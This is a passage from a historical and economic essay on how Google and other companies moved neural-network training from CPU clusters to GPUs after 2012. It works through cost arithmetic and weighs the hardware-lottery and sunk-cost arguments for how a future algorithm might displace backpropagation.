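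Even on identical tests, the scores would reflect differences between the networks as well as the machines. Project Adam is more informative because its network, which was similar to AlexNet, reached 29.8% accuracy on 22,000 categories using only CPUs. AlexNet's accuracy probably came mostly from its design and data, which a CPU cluster could also use. The GPUs lowered the cost, so two students and their supervisor could do this work on one home computer.

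### Google's experiment on three servers

Andrew Ng, who had coauthored the 2009 Stanford paper and both of Google's, also coauthored the GPU group's reply to DistBelief. Coates and colleagues built a cluster at Stanford from parts anyone could buy. Each server had two quad-core CPUs and four GTX 680 gaming cards with 4 GB of memory each. They stopped at four because it is hard to supply many more cards in one server with data, power and cooling. The full cluster had 16 servers and 64 GPUs, but a network the size of Google's needed only three servers, or 12 GPUs.

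What connected the servers was as important as the cards. The group used InfiniBand, a type of network common in supercomputers, which carries up to 56 gigabits per second. Suppose that every GPU holds a full copy of a network with 250 million parameters, and has to send its gradients to other machines. At four bytes each, that is 1 GB, or 8 gigabits:

ordinary Ethernet: 8 gigabits ÷ 1 gigabit per second = 8 seconds

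InfiniBand: 8 gigabits ÷ 56 gigabits per second = 0.14 seconds

The calculation is quick by comparison. If each parameter takes part in six operations per image, a batch of 96 images needs 144 billion operations. A GTX 680 running well-written code could do about a trillion per second, so the batch would take about 0.14 seconds. The card would be idle 98% of the time on Ethernet. It would still be idle half the time on InfiniBand, unless it could compute while sending data.

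Coates and colleagues therefore also reduced what the cards had to send. They used only model parallelism: all the cards worked on the same images, and each was responsible for one region of the picture. Take a 200-by-200-pixel color image divided among four cards in a two-by-two grid. Units in the first layer look at patches 20 pixels wide, spaced 4 pixels apart. A card with a 100-by-100 corner of the image can compute nearly all its units from its own pixels, and needs only an eight-pixel strip from its neighbors:

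(108 × 108 − 100 × 100) × 3 colors = 4,992 numbers per image

For a batch of 96 images, that is less than 2 MB, about 1/500 of the gigabyte in the earlier example. InfiniBand carries it in about a quarter of a millisecond. Higher layers have similar exchanges. The parameters never move between cards, because each card stores and updates the ones its own units use.

Google's memory objection holds for a single card that has to keep fetching parameters from its server, but it doesn't apply to this design. The 12 cards had 48 GB of memory in total, and the 1.8 billion parameters in the group's version of Google's network fill 7.2 GB, or 0.6 GB per card. The design also has no parameter servers, so it avoids the problem Microsoft's engineers later raised of GPUs waiting for one.

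Adding GPUs brought little extra speed for small networks, because each card had too little to compute between exchanges. The scheme also relies on units that each take input from only a small patch of the image, because in a fully connected layer every card would need values from the whole image. The group had to write much of the software itself. Its first GPU code reached only 300 billion operations per second, less than a third of the card's capacity, until the researchers slightly reshaped the network to suit the hardware.

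The three servers could train a billion-parameter network in a couple of days, compared with three days on Google's 1,000 machines. If each of Google's 16,000 cores had half the peak speed of a 2012 Xeon core, the cluster could do about 330 trillion operations per second, while the 12 cards could sustain about 12 trillion. The comparison is loose because the two groups may have made different numbers of passes over their data, but the difference is so large that Google's cluster must have used most of its capacity for something other than useful arithmetic.

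### A larger network that recognized less

Coates and colleagues used all 16 servers to train a network with 11.2 billion parameters, more than six times as many as Google's largest network. The parameters took up about 45 GB, or 0.7 GB on each of the 64 cards. One update of the top part of the network took less than 0.6 seconds, and a pass through 10 million YouTube images took about 17 hours. Training took roughly three days in total.

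They then repeated Google's test of how well the best single unit recognized each kind of object.

| Object | Always answering "no" | Best unit, 1.8 billion parameters | Best unit, 11.2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 64.7% | 88.2% | 86.5% |
| Upper bodies | 64.7% | 80.2% | 74.5% |
| Cats | 64.7% | 73.0% | 69.4% |

The larger network did worse on all three. Google's network had scored 81.7% on faces and 74.8% on cats, so the smaller Stanford network beat it on faces and came close on cats. More tuning improved the larger network's scores slightly. Coates and colleagues were surprised that the extra size did not help, and suggested that networks this big might need new algorithms.

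The GPU group had shown that it could train a network far larger than any of Google's, but not that the extra size was useful. The result also weakened Google's case for its CPU cluster, which rested on the benefits of very large networks. At least in learning from unlabeled video, those benefits had run out. Meanwhile, AlexNet had become the more influential model, though it had only a thirtieth as many parameters as the smaller Stanford network.

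### A million dollars against 20,000

In 2013 the magazine Wired reported that Google's machines had cost around 1 million dollars and the Stanford system around 20,000. The Register (2013) repeated both figures that June, crediting Wired, but wrote that the researchers had trained the 11-billion-parameter network on the 20,000-dollar system. That can't be right, because the large network used 64 graphics cards, which at about 500 dollars each would have cost 32,000 dollars without the servers. The price does fit the three-server version, whose 12 cards would have cost about 6,000 dollars, leaving about 14,000 for the servers and the InfiniBand equipment.

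The estimate of $1 million for Google's 1,000 machines is also rough. It works out to $1,000 per machine, less than the launch price of a single Xeon E5-2670. Google bought in bulk and its machines were probably older, but the true figure could easily have been higher.

Both numbers seem to cover equipment only. Adding electricity, cooling and the building would make the cluster look worse, since 1,000 servers use far more power than three. The GPUs would lose some of their advantage if the numbers also included the months that skilled programmers spent on the software, because anyone who buys three cheap servers still needs a team that can write fast CUDA code.

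The biggest omission is how long each group used its machines. The Stanford researchers had to buy their system, while Google needed its servers for only three days. If a million-dollar cluster lasts three years, three days of use cost about 2,700 dollars. For a single experiment, Google's existing servers were much cheaper than a new 20,000-dollar GPU system. By the eighth experiment, the GPU system would have been cheaper.

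## Three readings of what the shift shows about sunk hardware

Google had more reason than almost anyone to stay with CPU clusters, given its servers and DistBelief training software, but it still moved to accelerators. One reading is that a much better method wins no matter how much companies have spent on the old one. Another is that a method can't succeed until suitable hardware exists, and neural networks depended on GPUs that gamers had paid for. A skeptic could reply to both that Google gave up very little by switching, so the episode is a poor guide to what companies with expensive, specialized chips would do.

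These readings imply different futures for an algorithm that might one day replace backpropagation, the forward-and-backward procedure that trains today's networks.

### A much better method wins

The argument has four premises:

1. A sensible company compares only future costs, so what it paid for its old machines makes no difference.
2. A much better method saves more than the new machines and software cost.
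3. If the company hesitates anyway, a rival with no old machines can adopt the method and overtake it.
4. Google had more CPUs than its rivals and switched within a few years.

Suppose a training job takes 1,000 hours on an old machine that costs 50 cents an hour to run, or 50 hours on a new one that costs 4 dollars an hour, including its purchase. The job costs 500 dollars on the old machine and 200 on the new one. The old machine's purchase price is not part of the comparison. The three researchers behind AlexNet overtook the whole field with about 1,000 dollars' worth of graphics cards.

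The problem with this reading is that the hardware changed in 2012 but the learning method did not. DistBelief and AlexNet both used backpropagation, so Google could keep its algorithm and much of its expertise when it bought new chips. A company adopting a new algorithm would have to replace its expertise but might be able to keep its chips. A defender can answer that a saving matters equally whether it comes from a better chip or a better algorithm.

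Among published authors, Byrnes (2025) probably goes furthest in this direction in *Foom & Doom 1*. He works on the safety of brain-like AI, and he doubts that large language models (LLMs) will ever be able to found and run a billion-dollar company unaided. He expects a different algorithm to do it. His evidence that one exists is the human cortex, which he takes to be a single learning algorithm repeated across about 100 million similar units. He argues that this algorithm can't be very complicated because the instructions for building the whole brain fit in the genome.

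Byrnes guesses that such an algorithm could learn to human level on something like one gaming GPU, with a thousandth of the computing used to train LLMs in 2022. He thinks that once it did anything impressive, researchers would need at most about 30 person-years to take it well past human ability in nearly every field. Tens of thousands of groups could then train such a system.

If Byrnes is right, a huge fleet of GPUs would not protect its owner from rivals, but it would still be worth something. When a reader asked whether GPUs would remain useful, he replied that they would not be the best possible chips but should work well enough after some software development. He also expects the world to have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of human-level AIs.

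The estimate of one gaming GPU rests on Byrnes's opinions about what the brain computes, since nobody has a working algorithm to measure. A common objection is that if such a good algorithm existed, someone would have found it by now. Byrnes concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare, but points out that people took a long time to put wheels on suitcases. Language models have also improved quickly since he wrote the post, which makes it less likely that they lack something essential. He kept to his view in a note added in July 2026, arguing that LLMs may have needed many years of small efficiency gains, but mainly because they depend so heavily on data and computing power, whereas a brain-like algorithm would not.

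Other critics think companies have backed the wrong method but do not predict such a cheap replacement. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), LeCun, who helped develop convolutional networks, dismissed the idea that LLMs will reach human-level intelligence and said that hundreds of billions of dollars depend on it. His new company has raised over a billion dollars to build world models, which predict the results of a system's possible actions so that it can plan. These models would learn from video and other sensory data as well as text. He objects to what companies train, which leaves open whether they could train world models on the same chips. In *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*, Hennessy (2026) also thinks scaling up existing models alone is unlikely to produce human-level AI.

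*Hyperscalers could end up resembling airlines* (Ma, 2026) reports a similar warning from the psychologist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models. Marcus argues that more efficient systems could displace the best current ones and need far fewer expensive chips. He thinks some form of AI might justify the data centers, but that it is too early to bet on the current form.

None of these critics bases the argument on the 2012 shift. Byrnes reasons from the brain, for instance, and Marcus compares AI companies to airlines, which have high costs and thin margins. Nobody seems to have published the full argument with Google's switch as evidence.

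If this reading is correct, companies would adopt a much better algorithm within a few years, and those with the most hardware would switch about as quickly as the rest. A single clear case of leading companies keeping a much worse method for a decade because they owned the hardware for it would be strong evidence against this reading. So would evidence that Google switched late, or only after its old servers had worn out.

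### A method has to wait for suitable hardware

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is neural networks.

Sara Hooker's "The Hardware Lottery" starts from the premise that an idea needs several things at once and fails if any one is missing. In 1837 Charles Babbage designed a machine that could in theory carry out any computation, but he never built it, partly because he could not get parts made precisely enough. Others had to rediscover his main ideas a century later, when the technology existed to show that they worked.

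Neural networks were similarly delayed. According to Hooker, researchers invented backpropagation in 1963, reinvented it in 1976 and 1988, and first combined it with convolutional networks in 1989. Most of the field took deep networks seriously only after 2010. She blames the delay largely on CPUs, which are poor at multiplying large matrices because they fetch data from memory through a narrow channel.

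Building a better chip for neural networks was risky because, for decades, CPUs improved so fast that a specialized chip could be out of date soon after it was finished. A new chip also took two to three years and, by Hooker's figures, $30 million to $80 million to develop. Companies built some unusual machines in the 1980s and 1990s, but most suited programs that reasoned by logical rules, which dominated AI at the time. The few neural-network chips soon disappeared because they lacked a mass market like the one video games gave GPUs.

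AI researchers had no say in what chipmakers built, and Hooker writes that they came to treat hardware "as a sunk cost to work around". Hooker means that they took the available chips as a given, whereas in economics a sunk cost is money that has been spent and can't be recovered. The two senses are connected because money spent on one kind of chip determines which experiments are cheap, and so which ideas researchers try next. A company can correctly ignore what it paid for its GPUs when choosing what to try next, and still find that every promising method on its list runs well on GPUs.

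This is why Hooker thinks the lottery continues. Chip designers need a use that will last at least three years, so they optimize for networks that companies already use, and above all for matrix multiplication. The blog Computer Architecture Today also describes modern chips as concentrating on the commercially valuable operations of neural networks. Hooker's example of an idea this has hurt is the capsule network, a 2017 design meant to handle rotated objects better than convolutional networks do. Its unusual operations run reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and TPUs. Hooker doesn't claim that capsule networks are the future or that neural networks are a mistake, but she points out that brains learn from far fewer examples on about as much power as an electric shaver, and seem to adjust their connections locally instead of sending an error back through the whole network. There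 may therefore be a better method that appears to fail because today's chips run it badly.

#### How much of the wait was due to hardware?

Hooker overstates the contrast between CPUs and GPUs. She writes that a group repeated Google's cat experiment with two CPU cores and four GPUs, but the Stanford team used three servers with a total of 12 GPUs and 24 CPU cores. She also writes that it was impossible to train networks with many layers on CPUs, but Microsoft did this with Project Adam in 2014.

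Her own figures allow a rough estimate of how long neural networks would have waited without GPUs. She puts the improvement in processors between 1980 and 2010 at about a thousandfold, which is ten doublings in 30 years, or one every three years. A GPU of around 2010 was probably 10 to 20 times as fast as a CPU. At that rate, CPUs would have needed 10 to 13 years to catch up:

log₂(10) × 3 years ≈ 10 years

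log₂(20) × 3 years ≈ 13 years

GPUs saved neural networks roughly a decade, though the wait could have been longer because CPU progress was slowing, or shorter for a company willing to pay for a cluster. For most of the time between 1989 and 2012, no affordable machine of any kind was fast enough, and ImageNet's labeled photographs, which AlexNet also needed, did not exist. Hooker's argument still holds, because a decade is a long time for a good idea to look bad. But the accident of chip design explains less of what she calls the "lost decades".

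History also records the ideas that succeeded once suitable hardware arrived, but an idea that still lacks such hardware is hard to tell from a bad one. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to test whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

#### Hooker's later view

Hooker has since become more critical of spending on computing power itself. According to a summary by the training site DAIR.AI, her essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* argues that small models now routinely beat much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, for example, outperforms Falcon 180B with less than a twentieth as many parameters. She credits techniques that add little to the cost of training, such as having a small model learn from a large one's output. In *Why are AI bills exploding?* (Goldman, 2026), Hooker, who now runs the startup Adaption Labs, says that companies are deploying large numbers of AI agents that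 don't learn, and that models must learn continuously for costs to fall.

This sounds closer to the view that a better method wins regardless of past spending. But the small models in Hooker's examples are ordinary neural networks, built from the matrix products that GPUs handle well. She can consistently hold that clever methods beat sheer size among ideas that suit GPUs, and that ideas that don't suit them are never tested fairly.

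#### What the lottery predicts

On this reading, a new algorithm that runs well on existing accelerators could spread very quickly because companies have already bought the machines. One that runs badly on them might look inferior for years. It would attract little money until it produced results, which it couldn't do without money unless another industry happened to pay for the right chip. Even Byrnes, who expects GPUs to be good enough, thinks a new approach will struggle for attention and income until it can do something LLMs can't.

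But the cost of a chip is no longer such an obstacle. Ma reports that large technology companies expect to spend over 700 billion dollars on data centers and related equipment in 2026, and 80 million is about 0.01% of that. Even if a new chip now costs ten times as much, any of these companies could pay for one. An unfamiliar algorithm may instead lack someone at such a company who believes in it.

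The strongest evidence against the hardware lottery would be an algorithm that ran poorly on GPUs but gained support through small experiments and had a chip built for it within a few years. Hooker's historical case would also weaken if someone showed that networks trained on the small datasets of the 1990s would have performed poorly even on fast machines.

### Google had little to lose

The claim that 2012 is a poor guide starts from a detail that the cost comparison above left out. The old machine cost 50 cents an hour to use. Suppose that only 10 cents of this was electricity and upkeep, and the other 40 cents was what the machine could have earned on other work, such as answering web searches. If the machine can do nothing else, those 40 cents disappear:

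| | Cost per hour | Hours | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old machine, with other work available | $0.50 | 1,000 | $500 |
| Old machine, with no other use | $0.10 | 1,000 | $100 |
| New machine, purchase included | $4.00 | 50 | $200 |

A company should switch to GPUs if it can use its old machines for other work, and otherwise should keep training on them until they wear out. Google may therefore have switched because its CPUs were so useful elsewhere, although the switch seems to show nearly the opposite.

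The cat experiment also used up only about $2,700 of the value of Google's servers, which the team could then return to other jobs. Google never had to choose between writing off a large investment and falling behind, so we can learn little from its behavior about companies that do face that choice. Today's accelerators cost far more and have fewer other uses.

Nobody appears to have made this argument in print about 2012. The closest is *Hardware Hedging Scaling Risks*, an essay in which the pseudonymous writer Gwern asks what kinds of new training method would strand a data center with a million GPUs. If training came to consist mostly of searching through many possible answers, the data center would still be useful, because this work divides easily among machines. Its owner might only have overpaid by 20% to put all the GPUs in one place.

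The danger Gwern describes is a training method that has to take a very large number of small steps, one after another. A single training run might then use a hundred GPUs at most, and any more would only slow it down. The rest could still run older models, but they could not help train the new one. If a rival had a chip that took each step 50 times as fast, a run that took the rival six months would take the GPU owner 25 years. Gwern gives this scenario less than a 25% chance and thinks very large GPU data centers will probably succeed with something like the present approach. He still thinks a company spending over $100 billion should be willing to spend more than $100 million on insurance, such as options on specialized chips.

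That expectation is also the best defense of today's spending, since the chips would be stranded only if a very different algorithm appeared. Other defenders compare data centers to the railroads, whose capacity stayed useful after a period of overbuilding. In Ma's article, Marcus objects that most chips lose value as better ones come out. Railroad track lasts for decades, so the comparison seems weak for chips, though it may hold better for buildings and power lines.

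A skeptic about the 2012 shift can't make one forecast for every new algorithm. But judging from the table, an owner of specialized chips would probably keep using the old method longer than Google did, as long as both methods could do the same job. If the new method could do things the old one couldn't, the old chips' low electricity costs would matter little. The owner would have to switch and take a much larger loss than Google's.

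This reading would be wrong if Google lost a great deal on its CPU clusters, perhaps in software and expertise. It would also be much weaker if today's accelerators had plenty of other profitable work, as the servers of 2012 did.

### Four questions that divide the readings

Much of the disagreement comes down to matters of fact:

- **How fast did companies move?** If the owners of the largest CPU clusters adopted GPUs as quickly as everyone else, past spending probably didn't hold them back. A delay of several years would suggest that it did, perhaps through software more than machines.
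- **How much of the investment was truly sunk?** Google's switch is good evidence that companies will abandon an expensive investment only if the investment was expensive to abandon. If the servers simply moved to other work, it was not.
- **Could present chips run the new method?** If they could, a new algorithm would neither have to wait for hardware nor make the chips worthless. If they couldn't, it might face the kind of delay Hooker describes, and the owners of the chips might face the loss that Google avoided.
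- **How do present fleets differ from those of 2012?** The answer depends on their cost, how long they last and what else they can do. A fleet with no other profitable use gives its owner a reason to stay with the old method that Google never had.

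## How quickly companies rebuilt

Researchers took about a year to move to GPUs after AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in October 2012. Google took about three years to move its main training software, and its engineers used both CPUs and GPUs for most of that time. A researcher could start with one graphics card, but a company had to buy thousands, keep them running, and give its product teams software that worked on them.

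### From a closet to 40,000 GPUs

In March 2013, five months after AlexNet's win, Google bought DNNresearch, a company that Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever had set up the year before. Google was in effect hiring the three people who built AlexNet. *Google buys machine learning startup* (2013) reports that Google did not disclose the price. According to the University of Toronto's *U of T neural networks start-up acquired by Google* (2013), Google bought the company for its research on deep neural networks.

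When Krizhevsky arrived at Google, all of its machine-learning models ran on CPUs. Engineers had asked for GPUs before, but the infrastructure team had resisted because a second kind of machine would complicate the fleet. In *Genius Makers*, the journalist Cade Metz writes that Krizhevsky went to a local electronics store in his first days, bought a machine with a GPU, put it in a closet near his desk and connected it to Google's network. He then trained his networks on it much as he had in Toronto.

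The infrastructure team's reported objection is the clearest sign of resistance inside Google, but it concerned future upkeep, not the money already spent on CPUs. Running two kinds of server costs more than running one, and Google's speech researchers had listed similar drawbacks of GPUs in 2011. The team's mistake, if it made one, was expecting too little from neural networks.

Google changed course about a year later. In the spring of 2014, Dean and John Giannandrea, who oversaw the company's deep-learning group, planned an order of 40,000 Nvidia GPUs for $130 million. The finance department wanted to stop it, but Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, personally approved it because he thought Google's future was deep learning. These details also come from Metz's 2021 book, and Google doesn't seem to have published the figures itself.

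The price works out to $3,250 per card, more than six times what a GTX 580 cost at launch, so Google was probably buying Nvidia's more expensive server cards, unless the price included more than the cards. If each card could do 2 trillion operations per second, together they had about 240 times the estimated peak speed of the 1,000 machines in the YouTube experiment.

Dean gave the story some indirect support in a talk at Nvidia's 2015 developer conference. McCormick reports in *Jeff Dean Keynote at GTC 2015* that Dean said Google regularly used dozens of machines with up to eight GPUs each, so that hundreds of cards worked on a single model. If Metz is right, Google went from one machine in a closet to a nine-figure order in about a year.

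### Getting eight GPUs to work together

*One weird trick for parallelizing convolutional neural networks* (Krizhevsky, 2014) describes how to train a variant of AlexNet on one server with eight Nvidia K20 GPUs. The method takes advantage of the fact that the network's convolutional layers do 90% to 95% of the computation but hold only about 5% of the parameters, while its fully connected layers account for the rest.

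Krizhevsky used data parallelism for the convolutional layers and model parallelism for the fully connected layers, so the cards never had to exchange the latter's parameters. In a network of 60 million parameters, this reduces the gradients each card must exchange from 240 MB to about 12 MB. The cards must still send one another the outputs of the last convolutional layer, but these total only 4.7 MB for a batch of 128 images.

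One GPU trained the network in 98 hours, four took 26.8 hours and eight took 15.9. The top-1 error rose from 42.3% on one GPU to 42.9% on eight, because training with larger batches makes the network a little less accurate.

Earlier attempts had gone worse. Krizhevsky cites a group that used the same kind of parallelism in every layer and got a speed-up of only 2.2 times from four GPUs. Another group ran DistBelief's asynchronous updates on a GPU cluster with fast connections. Training on eight GPUs was 3.2 times as fast as on one, and the final error was 45%. So Google couldn't simply add GPUs to its servers and keep training as before.

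Even Krizhevsky's eight cards were only 6.2 times as fast as one, and the connections between them were largely to blame. In one of the fully connected layers, each card multiplies 4,096 inputs by the weights of its own 512 units:

4,096 × 512 × 2 = 4.2 million operations, or 2.1 microseconds at 2 trillion per second

4,096 inputs × 4 bytes = 16 KB, or 2.7 microseconds at 6 GB per second

The card therefore spends more time receiving the inputs than using them. The server also had its cards in two groups of four, and data passing between the groups had to go through main memory, which was slower.

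### An ImageNet winner trained on CPUs

Google won the 2014 ImageNet contest with GoogLeNet, which it trained on CPUs two years after AlexNet. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) reports that the team used only the CPU version of DistBelief. Krizhevsky was already training on eight GPUs at the same company. GoogLeNet's error, averaged over seven networks, was 6.7%, less than half of AlexNet's 15.3%.

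Google trained GoogLeNet on CPUs, but "Going Deeper with Convolutions" roughly estimates that a few high-end GPUs could have trained it within a week, with memory as the main limit. The network's 6.8 million parameters take up only 27 MB, but training also has to store each layer's outputs. The first layer alone produces 112 × 112 × 64, or about 803,000, numbers per image. For a batch of 128 images, that is 411 MB, 15 times the size of all the parameters.

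Szegedy and colleagues don't explain why they used CPUs. They probably did so because DistBelief was available and worked, and because rewriting the training code for GPUs would have taken time they preferred to spend on the network. GoogLeNet is the best evidence that Google's earlier investment slowed its move to GPUs, more because of the software than the servers. It also suggests that the delay did Google little harm, since the team won anyway.

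The hardware did influence the design. Szegedy and colleagues thought that sparse networks, in which most of the possible connections are missing, had stronger theoretical support. But computers of the time handled irregular sparse calculations so inefficiently that using them would not have been worthwhile even with a hundredfold reduction in arithmetic, so the team approximated a sparse network with small, dense blocks. This fits Hooker's argument that researchers choose ideas that suit their machines, but here the same idea suited both CPUs and GPUs.

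Google's papers from early 2015 still don't show a switch to GPUs. Ioffe and Szegedy's *Batch Normalization* (2015) describes training a version of the same network on a distributed system similar to DistBelief, but doesn't name the chip. Their method rescales the values inside a network to have a standard average and spread across each batch. With this and a few related changes, the network needed 2.1 million training steps instead of 31 million to reach the same accuracy. That reduction is about as large as the speedup from replacing a CPU with a GPU, and it required no new hardware.

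*FaceNet* (March 2015) seems to be the last clearly dated case of Google training a major image network on CPUs. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin trained their face-recognition networks on a CPU cluster for 1,000 to 2,000 hours, or about six to twelve weeks. They had time to test the effect of the amount of training data only on a smaller network, and even that took 700 hours per run.

### Two accounts of 2014

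The designers of Google's second TPU, its first chip for training, later wrote that when their project began in 2014, training "took place on clusters of CPUs". Jouppi, who co-wrote that account, describes the same project differently in *Architectures for the AI Era* (2025), writing that Google was training on both CPUs and GPUs.

"CPUs and GPUs" is the more accurate description, because Krizhevsky had been training on GPUs at Google since 2013. But the other account may have been meant to describe only the largest jobs. It also mentions asynchronous updates and parameter servers, which DistBelief used, and important networks such as GoogLeNet and FaceNet still ran on CPUs.

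The two accounts may also refer to slightly different times. Jouppi mentions GPUs when explaining the number format of the new chip, which had to give the same results as Google's existing software on both CPUs and GPUs. The designers could have chosen that format in 2015, and by February of that year the press was describing DistBelief as able to run on either CPUs or GPUs.

Jouppi also recalls that in late 2014, while the first TPU was being manufactured, the team realized that a lack of training capacity was limiting how many models Google could produce. The first TPU could not help because it only ran trained networks. Google therefore decided to build its own training chip. It made this decision within months of its reported GPU order and well before it had moved its main software to GPUs.

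### Replacing DistBelief

Google released TensorFlow, the successor to DistBelief, in November 2015. Dean and Monga (2015) credited DistBelief with scaling training to thousands of cores and improving speech recognition in the Google app by 25%. Abadi, Agarwal and colleagues (2015) reported that more than 50 teams at Google and its sister companies had used DistBelief to put neural networks into products. Dozens of DistBelief's users inside Google had already switched to TensorFlow. In May 2016, Abadi, Barham and colleagues (2016) reported that more than 60 teams at Google had used TensorFlow over the past year.

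GPUs were only one reason for the change. In slides for a 2015 tutorial at the machine-learning conference NIPS, Google's researchers called DistBelief good for production but "not very flexible for research". Anyone who wanted to try a new rule for updating parameters had to modify the parameter server, which Google's engineers had written in C++ for speed. Most people training networks preferred simpler languages such as Python.

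In TensorFlow, a programmer describes a network as a graph of operations, such as matrix products, connected by the arrays of numbers that pass between them. Each operation can have one version for CPUs and another for GPUs. The software estimates on which device each operation would finish soonest, counting the time needed to move its data.

If a matrix product takes 100 milliseconds on the CPU and 5 on the GPU, and copying its inputs to the GPU takes 10, TensorFlow runs it on the GPU, because 15 milliseconds is less than 100. A smaller operation that takes 1 millisecond on the CPU and 0.1 on the GPU, with the same copying time, stays on the CPU. When data must move between chips, TensorFlow adds the instructions to send and receive it.

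TensorFlow, Google's successor to DistBelief, made later changes of hardware easier. To support a new chip, Google's engineers had to write new versions of the operations, but the product teams could keep most of their own code. Abadi and colleagues wanted this because they found it hard to predict which kind of chip would become popular next. DistBelief had tied its users to one way of training, and Google worked to avoid the same problem with TensorFlow.

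A month after the release, Szegedy and other image researchers at Google published *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015), which describes Inception-v3, a descendant of GoogLeNet. They trained 50 copies at once in TensorFlow, each on its own Nvidia Kepler GPU. The Kepler generation dates from 2012 and includes the K20, so the cards could well have come from the 2014 order.

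Inception-v3 needs about 4.8 billion multiply-adds per image, over three times as many as GoogLeNet. Each multiply-add counts as two operations, and a full training step takes three times as many operations as a forward pass, so 100 passes through 1.2 million images take about 3.5 × 10¹⁸ operations. If each GPU did a trillion operations per second, like the Stanford group's GTX 680s, 50 of them would need about 20 hours, plus time spent waiting for one another. A server with two 2012 Xeons, running at 30% of its peak, would need nearly seven months.

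Google's image researchers therefore moved from CPUs to GPUs between September 2014 and December 2015. Szegedy and others used Kepler cards again, this time 20 of them, in *Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet and the Impact of Residual Connections on Learning* (February 2016).

The change is harder to date for Google's products. TensorFlow also ran on CPUs, so a team that adopted it in 2015 did not necessarily start using GPUs. Abadi and colleagues mention networks with hundreds of billions of parameters that trained on many hundreds of machines, but they don't say which chips the machines used. Those networks would have been far too large for the GPUs of the time unless Google split them among many cards, so memory limits may have kept some of the largest jobs on CPUs.

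### Inference moved later

Companies had less reason to move inference to GPUs. Google's researchers had found in 2011 that a CPU could keep up with live speech, and every data center already had CPUs. Google began using a neural network for speech recognition in 2012. In the two years to early 2015, according to McCormick, it launched more than 50 products that used deep learning, which greatly increased the computing needed for inference.

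In November 2015 Dean told Wired that Google used GPUs to run its services as well as to train them. He did not say when this began or how much of the work GPUs did, so they may still have handled only a small part of it. The same month, Fortune (2015) described GPUs, usually from Nvidia, as the best hardware for TensorFlow. Nvidia introduced two new accelerators that week, one of them mainly for inference.

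By then Google was also using its first TPU, a specialized chip, as an alternative to CPUs and GPUs for inference. It had begun designing the chip in late 2013, before it placed its large GPU order.

### Facebook, Baidu, Microsoft and Amazon

Facebook's researchers were using several GPUs at once by the end of 2013. In *Multi-GPU Training of ConvNets* (2013), Yadan and colleagues trained a copy of AlexNet in 6.6 days by splitting it between two GPUs. Four GPUs took longer, 7.2 days, with data parallelism alone, but only 4.8 days with data and model parallelism combined. Krizhevsky cited this group's 2.2-fold speed-up. In December 2015, Facebook announced Big Sur, an eight-GPU server it had designed for neural networks, and published the design for others to use.

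Baidu, the Chinese search company, hired Andrew Ng in May 2014. By January 2015 its researchers had trained an image-recognition system called Deep Image on 36 servers, each with four GPUs, connected by InfiniBand. The design was close to the one Ng's group had built at Stanford, but with more than twice as many servers. Ioffe and Szegedy list Deep Image's error of 6.0% among the best results before their own.

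Microsoft was still training on CPUs with Project Adam in 2014. By the end of 2015, Nvidia was listing Microsoft, Facebook and Baidu among the companies adopting its GPUs for deep learning. This suggests that Microsoft, like Google, had both CPU and GPU systems at the same time.

Amazon had rented out servers with Nvidia GPUs since November 2010, two years before AlexNet. Small groups could therefore use GPUs without buying them, although the early rental machines were mainly for scientific and engineering work. *Artificial intelligence providing superhuman growth for NVIDIA*, a sponsored DIGITIMES article from June 2016, lists Amazon, Microsoft, Alibaba and Baidu among the companies using Nvidia's GPUs for both training and inference.

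Nvidia had an obvious interest in naming as many customers as possible, and those customers may still have been using CPUs. The details Facebook and Baidu published about their own systems are better evidence. Both companies were training on several GPUs before Google's image researchers stopped using CPUs.

### Papers and sales

*Demystifying Parallel and Distributed Deep Learning* (Ben-Nun and Hoefler, 2018) reviewed 240 papers on training with many processors, of which 147 described their hardware. GPUs were the most common choice from 2013 onward, the first full year after AlexNet. From 2015, the usual setup was several machines with GPUs or other accelerators.

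The number of machines per experiment was very high with DistBelief's CPU clusters, fell when researchers could do the same work on a few GPUs, and rose again from 2015 as companies connected more GPU servers into clusters. Google's experience of splitting networks among machines probably became useful again, even though its DistBelief code did not.

The survey says more about researchers than about companies. Ben-Nun and Hoefler found most of their papers by following references from well-known ones, and product teams rarely publish papers. Nvidia's sales are a better measure of what companies bought. Its annual reports give these figures for revenue from data centers:

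| Fiscal year ending in January | Data-center revenue, millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 317 |
| 2016 | 339 |
| 2017 | 830 |
| 2018 | 1,932 |

Sales grew only 7% in the year Google released TensorFlow, then more than doubled in each of the next two years. DIGITIMES reports revenue of $143 million for one quarter in spring 2016, up 63% from a year earlier and 47% from the previous quarter. Those growth rates imply revenue of $88 million a year earlier and $97 million in the previous quarter, so most of the increase came within three months. Large-scale buying began about three and a half years after AlexNet and about three years after GPUs became the usual choice in research.

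These figures include supercomputers and other uses besides neural networks, and they leave out the gaming cards that many researchers bought. If Google had received and paid for its entire reported $130 million order of cards in the fiscal year ending in January 2015, it would have provided 41% of Nvidia's data-center revenue. That is possible, but the deliveries may have continued into the following year.

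### What set the pace?

Software probably caused the longest delay. According to Metz, Google ordered its GPUs in the spring of 2014, about a year and a half before it released TensorFlow. The popular programs for training on GPUs, such as Caffe, Theano and Torch, were designed for a single machine, and Google wanted to use many. Software also determined how much work a GPU could do. Abadi and colleagues report that two later versions of cuDNN, Nvidia's library of neural-network routines, made several popular image networks two to four times faster, so companies that bought GPUs early did not get all of that speed at first.

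The memory problem became less serious. Memory per card rose from 3 GB on the GPUs used to train AlexNet to 12 GB on the Titan X of 2015, while the best image networks shrank from over a billion parameters to GoogLeNet's few million. Google's engineers had wrongly expected useful networks to keep growing during those few years, at least in image recognition.

Connecting the cards was harder because ordinary servers lacked the space, power and fast links that groups of GPUs needed. Google Research's *Computer Systems for Machine Learning* describes how the company's deep-learning team helped its data-center engineers design clusters with many GPUs and fast connections between machines. In 2014, Microsoft's engineers doubted that GPUs could work with parameter servers. But Abadi and colleagues point out that by 2016 another group had built a parameter server for GPUs that gave good speed-ups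 on modest clusters.
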